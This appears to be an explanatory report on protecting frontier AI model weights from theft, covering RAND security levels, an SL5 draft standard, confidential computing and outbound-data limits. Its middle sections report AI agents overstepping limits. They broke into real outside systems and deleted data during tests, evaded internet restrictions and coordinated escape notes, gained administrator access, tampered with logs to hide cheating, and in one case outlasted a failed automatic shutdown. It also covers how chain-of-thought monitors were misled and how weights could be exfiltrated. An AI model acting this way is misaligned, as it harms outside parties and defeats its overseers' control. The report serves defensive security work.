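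Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true. A different kind of copying has become public since then. In September 2026, American agencies warned that six Chinese firms had imitated leading models by collecting the models' answers on a large scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

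A lack of reported thefts would be weak evidence that thieves cannot get at the weights or do not want them, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the thief has every reason to keep quiet. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and officials told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

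How much the silence proves can be worked out. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the public record, that someone has stolen a leading model. Let *d* be the probability that such a theft would by now have been both noticed and made public. If the record is empty, the probability of a theft falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p*, the probability that a theft has occurred before considering the public record, is 20%. If 90% of thefts become public, the absence of any known theft lowers this probability to about 2%. That detection rate might fit criminals who publish the weights or demand a ransom. If only 10% become public, which is closer to what we would expect with a foreign intelligence service, the probability falls only to about 18%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not been stealing leading models, but poor evidence about states.

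### The model as an insider

In security, "insider threat" means harm done by someone with legitimate access. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders, by which they meant people, were a significant source of risk. Since then, developers have started using their own models internally as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the results. An agent may write the company's code, hold passwords and run on the same network as the company's most valuable files.

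The draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, calls misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) a distinct insider threat but sets no specific controls for them.

The extreme case is self-exfiltration, in which a model sends its own weights out of the developer's systems. This is difficult because computing answers from its weights doesn't give a model access to the file that stores them, just as having a brain doesn't let a person read off its connections. The model would need permission to read the file, an outside network connection, and a machine elsewhere to receive the copy. Sending a two-terabyte file at 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours. To keep running, the copy would then need powerful processors paid for by someone else.

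No model is publicly known to have done this outside an experiment. In 2026, however, models at two leading companies got onto the internet when they were not supposed to. They did not steal weights, but their actions there are the best evidence so far about models as insiders.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Each occurred during a hacking test in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the tests did have it because an outside partner had set them up wrongly.

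- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into several outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
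- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

All four models were working on the exercise they had been given. Anthropic found that they were reckless and showed what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between copies and no aim beyond the task. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its session with stronger hints that the systems were real, it acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

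In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It is unclear how far this result applies to real systems, because the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months. One of these incidents, involving Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after an earlier search of some 141,000 transcripts for this kind of event had missed it. If a developer can overlook a break-in by its own model for seven months, with a full transcript on file, a careful human thief could presumably go undetected for at least as long.

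Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### OpenAI's two incidents

The events at OpenAI in July 2026 were closer to an inside job. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to work alone and without internet access got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a shared internal service and passed on what they had learned about getting out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

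From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. OpenAI's list of what the agents reached does not include model weights. The cluster supported the virtual machines on which agents work and was some distance from the weights, but a thief trying to reach the weights would look for administrator access and stored secrets. OpenAI responded by isolating the main model's weights and tightening access to weights generally.

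The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test they were trying to pass, in which 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had got it. No agent is known to have tried to copy itself. But the motive makes only a limited difference to a security team, because an agent looking for test answers would need much the same access as one trying to escape.

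RAND's scale does not fit a developer's own agents very well. Its classes assume that a large team is expensive and slow to assemble, and neither is true of these agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. They had the headcount of an OC5 operation and the inside access of an OC3 operation, but they worked for a week rather than years. However, copies of one model cannot replace 1,000 specialists in different fields, and these copies got in each other's way.

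Some of the copies read the message board and refused to join in, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use. How models tend to behave depends heavily on the setting, as it did in Casey and colleagues' game, and developers often test their most capable models in the least restrained setting.

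The second incident, on 20 September, was smaller. A research model in training found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a question it had been given. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

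OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month it announced that such models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November it described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. These include a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (凤凰网, 2026). If that system fails, the most advanced models also stop. OpenAI concedes that a more capable model might still get through its barriers, and it has its strongest models continually search for gaps.

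Thirty-five seconds is far too short to move terabytes, but those seconds are counted only from when someone or something gives the order. In July the agents were active inside OpenAI's network for days before the alert that led to their discovery, and one of the company's teams had noticed early signs in late May.

### Why a tendency to deceive matters here

A model's propensity to deceive is a side issue when a person steals the weights, but it becomes central when the model itself is the insider, because there may be no person who intends the theft.

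A security team rarely sees an intrusion directly. It relies on logs, alerts and scan results, and normally trusts the output of its own tools, which is reasonable when the tools are simple programs and the suspect is a person who cannot write the reports. That trust is much less reasonable when a model does the security work, explains it and perhaps also reviews the explanation, because the model could be the suspect.

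Developers already depend on models in this way. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those because there were too many for people to read. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is decent evidence that it worked.

Many of these checks examine the model's "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before it acts. Research has shown that these notes do not always reflect a model's real aims. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their notes.

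When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, those that relied on the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. But the anti-hacking filters that come with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied closely.

People had made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, Anthropic gave the first account of three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and said Claude had attacked the targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

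Whether Mythos 5 deceived anyone depends on the definition. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what the model believed, and its internal signals gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own statements. Park and colleagues' broader definition fits better. The distinction is of little help to the security team, since a sincere but biased report would have misled the monitor just as much as a lie.

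Greenblatt reports that agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to keep the scorer from detecting their cheating. Nothing suggests that they were covering up a theft, but a log that an agent can alter is not independent evidence of what the agent did.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors, which were not running on the tests in question, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so catching this incident is an easier test than catching a new one. An AI insider that behaved differently, or whose chain of thought revealed less, might not be caught.

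Tests of a model's propensity to deceive have missed serious problems before, so it is risky to reserve the strictest precautions for models that score badly. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality. A low deception score is useful, but it would be rash to give a model access to its own weights on that basis.

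## Security levels and the controls each one demands

RAND defines its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacks a developer should be able to stop. A developer at SL3, for example, should be able to stop an OC3 operation, such as one by a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that a system would probably need at minimum. The researchers placed each measure by identifying the weakest class of attacker with a realistic chance of using the route it blocks.

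RAND warns that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A company could meet every SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights through one forgotten copy, while another could skip several and be just as safe by other means. The experts behind the benchmarks largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued over details at SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

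The levels could still define "rigorous" in Park and colleagues' proposal, as long as someone judges whether a particular developer's protections work.

### The five levels

SL1 should stop amateurs. It consists of ordinary good practice at a technology company: two-factor authentication, software updates within two weeks, a log of who opened the weights, and a yearly review by the company's own staff. Much of this comes with a commercial cloud service, and the security team can be one person. A professional hacker with a few weeks would still have many ways in, including phishing and unpatched software flaws.

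SL2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. Its measures are mostly familiar but hard to apply everywhere. Staff use a physical security key to reach anything sensitive. The security team tests colleagues with fake phishing emails, and someone qualified is on call day and night. Insiders are the main remaining weakness. RAND leaves them out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks showed that this gap is serious.

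SL3 adds protection against insiders and crime syndicates. The security team must assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a colleague's password, knowledge of a flaw nobody else has found, or a job at the company. People with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. All staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. This training is sensible because, according to a US Defense Department finding that RAND cites, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data. The security team grows to at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger. Suppliers who could reach sensitive material need security as good as the developer's own.

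A rule based on deception alone would probably require SL3, since fraudsters can't mount attacks beyond OC3. The SL3 benchmark does not have to block the eight attack routes that only states can realistically use.

SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the leading cyber powers, though a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states could still succeed. At critical points, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or assurances about software, and wants the protections built into specialised equipment. Staff with sensitive access work on stripped-down computers with few features to attack. The company vets its investors, who could otherwise press for access, and gives its security team of about 100 people a veto over products and working practices.

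SL5 is meant for those operations, but its definition is more cautious than those of the lower levels. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart the matching attackers, while a system at a lower level "can likely thwart" them. SL5 requires armed guards at the site and bars anyone from working alone with the system. Executives may also need bodyguards. If staff lose the key to a copy of the weights, that copy cannot be recovered. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. Even SL5 would not fully prevent distillation of the model from the answers that customers receive.

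### One set of weights, from SL2 to SL4

At SL2, a developer stores a trained model's weights encrypted on company servers and never on a laptop. Researchers may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, as long as every copy gets the same protection and the company checks for stray copies. The whole development team may have access. The company logs what they do, and nobody can edit the log afterwards.

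To move to SL3, the company first restricts copies of the model's weights. It keeps them in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for serving customers, all on dedicated machines. Researchers can no longer make a copy whenever they need one, because each new copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Only 20 people have the technical ability to make a copy.

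The next change is that almost nobody can read the file directly. RAND suggests three ways for people to work with weights they cannot easily carry off:

- They use a small set of software functions that the security team has checked. Someone running the model, for instance, sends in text and gets text back.
- They run whatever code they like, but a strict limit applies to how much data comes out. At most 100 people have this kind of access.
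- They handle the weights freely in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, and bring no storage devices in or out. At most 50 people may do this.

The first option is harder than it sounds, because a thief could call even a function that looks up a single weight once for every weight in the model. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals also fail the test, because they have to read all the weights.

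Limits on how many people can access the weights were among the most disputed controls. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make a low limit easier to work with, because researchers who can run experiments without seeing the weights don't need access to them.

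At SL3, two people also have to approve every change to sensitive code, even in an emergency. SL4 adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code people use to access the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one, approve it from another and finish overnight.

SL4 also requires the weights to be isolated in a protected setup, which might be one machine or an entire data centre. Its only links to the outside pass through simple devices that can't run arbitrary programs. Secure processors and a physical limit on outgoing data protect the weights further. Phones and laptops must stay outside. Guards and locks prevent any one person, or even two people together, from reaching the machines without further approval. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't offer this, so a developer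 that rents its computers may have to negotiate special terms or build its own site.

Attack tests get tougher as the security level rises. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tries to break in. At SL3, an elite team gets the system's design, its source code, an employee's login and a large budget, so that it can act as an insider. At SL4, the team must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and it tests the doors and guards as well as the software. A program inside the isolated setup also keeps trying to copy itself to the internet, so that the developer can find gaps before a thief does.

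RAND asks for two "independent security layers" at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should hold even if all the others have failed. If each layer fails independently with probability *f*, all *n* layers fail with probability *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *f* is 10%, that probability is 1% for two layers and 0.01% for four.

But real layers share staff, suppliers and software. Let *c* be the chance that one weakness, such as a bribed administrator, defeats them all at once. The chance of total failure is then

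*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *c* is 1%, four layers leave a risk of about 1.01% and eight leave about 1.00%. Doubling the layers barely reduces the risk, so the company would do better to look for what the layers have in common.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft standard for the highest level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and new chips take years to plan, so this first version covers only measures that need an early start.

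The draft standard is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company's models might be worth more for the research they do internally than for what customers pay to use them. The standard protects "covered models", meaning those that pass a capability threshold chosen by the developer. A model that is good at deceiving people would therefore be covered only if its developer's thresholds happened to include it. Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft also aims to prevent tampering and sabotage.

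The SL5 draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control restricts unescorted entry to people with a clearance chosen by the organisation, and the draft requires the highest of its own five staff grades. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

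The developer trains and uses its covered models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. This network can span several sites, including city offices. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, and only machines in these enclaves have direct access to the weights. Every program in an enclave must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there, so nobody can use an enclave to try out new code. Experiments that don't need the weights, including those that the models themselves design and run, take place in confined areas of the wider network.

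Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a flaw or a back door, an eavesdropper must still break the other's encryption. The calculation about shared weaknesses supports using different suppliers, because two devices from the same supplier might have the same flaw.

The buildings follow US rules for facilities that handle intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, generally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors so that no one can slip in behind a colleague. Shielding blocks the radio signals that all electronics give off, and cabinets around the enclave's machines must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the cabinets are needed because a state could read secrets from the signals,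 and because an advanced model might vary the signals on purpose to communicate with the outside.

Staff fall into five grades, called sensitivity levels.

| Grade | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, a standard confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees, notice of travel |
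| SenL-5 | Close monitoring of work with protected systems, special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 for the highest, SenL-5. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal on the protected network is in these areas, an ordinary researcher would need either SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to put a large share of them through its most intrusive vetting or hire many escorts.

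The supply-chain rules require a list of all direct suppliers ranked by how critical they are, regular reviews of each, and contracts that hold subcontractors to the same requirements. Staff inspect important hardware for tampering, using X-rays if necessary, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery. The draft also treats outside data as part of the supply chain, since an attacker could poison it. New data stays in a separate area until automated screening clears it, and people review at least some of what the screening flags. This could help against planted triggers like those in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, though Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

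### Costs and open questions

The most obvious drawback of strict security is slower research. An engineer who can now change a line of code and rerun it within a minute would have to wait for testing and signing whenever the code used the weights. Research on model internals would slow the most, because much of it requires direct access to the weights. Some of that research aims to detect and reduce deception, so strict security against theft could delay work that makes the same models safer to use.

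The draft might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Machines that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, in volumes comparable to the weights themselves. The draft prohibits direct connections between enclaves in different buildings and requires any large transfer to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange by disk for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative. They also say it is unresolved whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a state, even with several encryption devices in series.

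It is also unclear how a company would sell access to a model kept behind an air gap. In *Security*, a talk given the year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) asked whether developers could keep serving models at SL5 at all. RAND's version of SL5 allows it, but only from tamper-proof devices that nobody had yet built. A company could put a second, less protected copy online for customers, but a thief would then go after that copy.

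Vetting is probably the hardest problem. A private employer can ask for a life history and call references, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign service. States train people and place them in sensitive jobs years before making use of them. Thiergart and colleagues call their five grades the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to do better. Privacy rules in California and Illinois may also limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

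Thiergart said government clearances are too slow for the industry, which also relies heavily on engineers who aren't US citizens. She thought that the extreme separation of information common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Her suggestions for policymakers included cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a given security level.

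In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked partnerships between government and private developers sixth among the most important tasks in the field. Another reason to involve outsiders is that the draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its secure buildings, and lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives any real assurance.

### Training methods

Even if a developer keeps its model weights safe, someone could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study based on the views of 20 experts, examines this kind of theft. "Insights" here means the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from the design of a model to the tricks for running it. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language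 models needed to reach a given level of performance.

Limits on copies and outgoing data help protect enormous weights files, but they are of little use against a researcher who remembers an insight that may fit in a few sentences. The study's participants said the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked in a conversation at a party. The study therefore adds routes of theft that hardly matter for weights, such as looking over someone's shoulder on a train, drawing a researcher into conversation at a conference, or hiring a recent former employee.

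A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can be applied to every later model by anyone with the computing power and engineers. For deception, the most worrying methods are probably those that improve a model after its main training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these are relatively cheap to apply and could let a small team strengthen a model that anyone can download. If a developer discovered a simple way to make models much more persuasive, a fraudster who stole the method could apply it to a free model without stealing the developer's weights. A rule that protected only the weights of deceptive models would not prevent this.

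The study proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each building on the matching protection for weights. The levels' central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it.

| Level | How the company divides its methods | Other effects on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Very few |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
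| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and lists of members | No personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the top compartments | No remote work on protected methods, living quarters on site |

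The higher levels would disrupt work more when applied to methods than to weights, because a company can lock up a file without changing how most people work but can't do the same with conversations. They also conflict with how research is done, since many advances come from combining ideas across teams. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be necessary against states and very expensive, but they differed on whether any company's secrets justified them. A developer can choose different levels for weights and methods, and the study gives the example of a company that holds its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

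### Where leading developers stand

Statements of intent are easier to find than evidence. Google describes one of its targets as level 2+, and members of the SL5 Task Force are working towards SL5 by the end of the decade. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for their help, but they note that this does not imply endorsement, and it doesn't commit either company to the standard.

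To demonstrate that it meets a security level, a developer would have to show that the matching attacks fail, but the field has no agreed way to do that. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the things still to be developed, and specifications for top-tier attack tests second in cost-effectiveness.

The most specific public estimate is an informal one from May 2025, when Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that companies did not publish this information. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids, so even the lower end of her estimate may have been too high for some companies. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues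 could say only that many developers had probably adopted the basic measures of ISL1 and ISL2.

Developers have very likely improved their security since that talk, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI isolated the weights of its main model only after its July 2026 incident. Isolated storage is one of the first things RAND asks for at SL4, which suggests that OpenAI had not fully reached that level when the incident occurred.

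## Keeping weights inside the data centre

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and a human intruder could one day do the same. A developer therefore needs defences that work even when an attacker is already inside the network. It can make the weights unreadable outside approved chips, limit how fast data leaves the building, and check the model's answers for hidden data.

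### Decrypting weights only inside the chip

Encrypting model weights on a disk or during a transfer is routine, but protecting them while the model runs is harder because the processor needs the unencrypted values to compute. On an ordinary server, the weights then sit unencrypted in memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by processing data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine, even from administrators.

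*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes three properties of confidential-computing hardware. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the operating system never has. Integrity means it protects this memory against tampering. Attestation means it issues a signed record of the software it loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so someone elsewhere can check what a machine is running before trusting it.

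A developer can use attestation to decide which machines get the key to its weights:

1. The developer keeps the weights encrypted and stores the key on a separate server.
2. When a machine starts, its chips compute a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key of their own.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
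4. If both are in order, the server sends the key to the weights in a form that only that machine can open.

An intruder who takes over the operating system then finds only encrypted data. If he alters the protected software, its fingerprint changes and the decryption key never arrives. This should stop a criminal who breaks in remotely, a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, or an AI agent with stolen passwords. It does not stop someone who can get his own program onto the approved list, so it works only with strict rules on who may approve code.

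### Gaps in current chips

A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, receives data and instructions from an ordinary processor, called the host. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the link between the host and the GPU and the links among GPUs, and each GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that this still falls short of SL5. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host, not on the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, also treats this area as critical, because it holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks the host's protection could therefore also reach the weights.

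Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. *CloakLM* explains that NVIDIA's system controls who may read the GPU's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights every time the model used them would slow it too much. Someone who managed to connect a probe to that memory could read the weights directly.

The host is an easier physical target. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between an Intel or AMD processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys that the processor uses to sign attestations. With such a key, a thief could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one and obtain the key to the weights from the key server. SC Media reports that the stolen keys could also be used to breach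 NVIDIA's GPU protection, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel (2025) said that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope.

The thief may not have to enter the developer's building. A signing key from any genuine processor of the right type might be enough, unless the key server accepts only machines that the developer has registered. Some attacks need no physical contact. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how the root secret behind attestation was extracted from an older AMD server chip using only software.

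Even an intact chip could leak weights through operations it permits. Each operation might be harmless by itself, but a long series of them could copy the weights out, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. They see two promising remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the host from the trusted part of the system and has the AI chip check that tasks arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. That requires no help from the chip maker but may make the developer's software more complicated.

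For SL5, the draft standard requires the AI chip to store its keys where the host cannot reach them and to block the host from its memory before decrypting anything. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable chips will exist in time. Until they do, a developer worried about state attackers has to rely on guards and locked cabinets to stop them from physically probing its machines.

Many developers do not use even the protection they can already buy. *CloakLM* reports that this protection adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20% and that most models in service run without it. NVIDIA can protect at most one rack of chips as a unit, and a single unprotected machine in a larger group leaves a gap in the protection.

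### Scrambling weights in memory

*CloakLM*, published in June 2026, offers a cheaper measure for developers who run their models on rented hardware. Standard software stores a model's weights in GPU memory in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. The CloakLM program loads the layers in random order and scatters their pieces across memory. It can also reshuffle them periodically, and it fills the link between host and GPU with harmless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

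The researchers tested CloakLM by copying GPU memory and trying to put the pieces back in order. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM's extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Scrambling took up to three seconds and had no measurable effect on the speed of answers, but the extra traffic made a model with 14 billion weights take about 16 seconds longer to load.

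The evidence that CloakLM protects against a thief who taps the link between host and GPU is weaker. The researchers had no tapping hardware, so they simulated the attack in software, and they tested it on a simple two-way classifier, not a language model. With CloakLM running, the stolen classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

CloakLM's stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights in memory are still readable numbers in the wrong order, and the tests used known methods of reassembly, so a thief with a better method might succeed. The program could slow a theft by another customer on the same hardware or by a technician with a probe. But it assumes the host is trustworthy, and an intruder with administrator access to the host could look up where each piece is. Confidential computing protects against that intruder but not against the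 probe, so the two measures complement each other.

### Locking weights on a customer's machines

Sometimes weights leave the developer's data centre legitimately. The Mistral leak began with an employee of a customer, and customers increasingly want to run leading models on infrastructure they control. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for this situation. It keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's machine attests that it meets the developer's conditions. Each exchange includes a single-use challenge so that nobody can replay an old attestation. The developer can also withdraw access later.

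OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration does not confirm this, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. A developer would still have to test the exchange on the machines it planned to use.

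A sound implementation would also accept signatures made with a key that a thief had extracted from a chip, because those signatures would be valid. This weakness is more serious on a customer's premises than in the developer's building, since the customer has time to open the machines. Withdrawing access later prevents new launches but does not affect a decrypted copy that someone has already taken. The standard could probably stop an employee who wanted to post the file online, but not a government with a hardware laboratory.

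### Limiting how fast data can leave

If the hardware protection fails, an intruder who can read the weights still has to move them out. A file of *S* bits takes *S*/*R* seconds over a connection that carries *R* bits per second. If he first compresses the file by a ratio *c*, only *S*/*c* bits have to travel, so the time is

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *R*).

For a trillion-weight model's two-terabyte file, *S* is 16 trillion bits.

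| Outbound rate | Uncompressed | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

The SL5 draft puts a physical limit on the data leaving each weight enclave, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights. Such a limit doesn't depend on logs, alerts or honest reports, so it works equally well against a remote hacker and against a model that deceives the people monitoring it.

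The limit is useful only if the model's legitimate output is much smaller than its weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, one megabit per second would serve 360,000 people, which is ample for a company's own researchers. A public service with 100 million such users would need about 280 megabits per second, enough to send out a two-terabyte file in 16 hours.

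A developer can lower the outbound data rate it needs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only combined results. They have not yet proposed specific limits.

A thief can get around the limit by carrying out a disk. The limit also has to cover a site's total output, because 10,000 servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. It does not protect small secrets such as passwords. But slowing a theft may be enough where deception is the concern. Free models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a thief who needed a year to get the weights would gain little deceptive capability beyond what he could download by then.

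### How far a thief could compress a model

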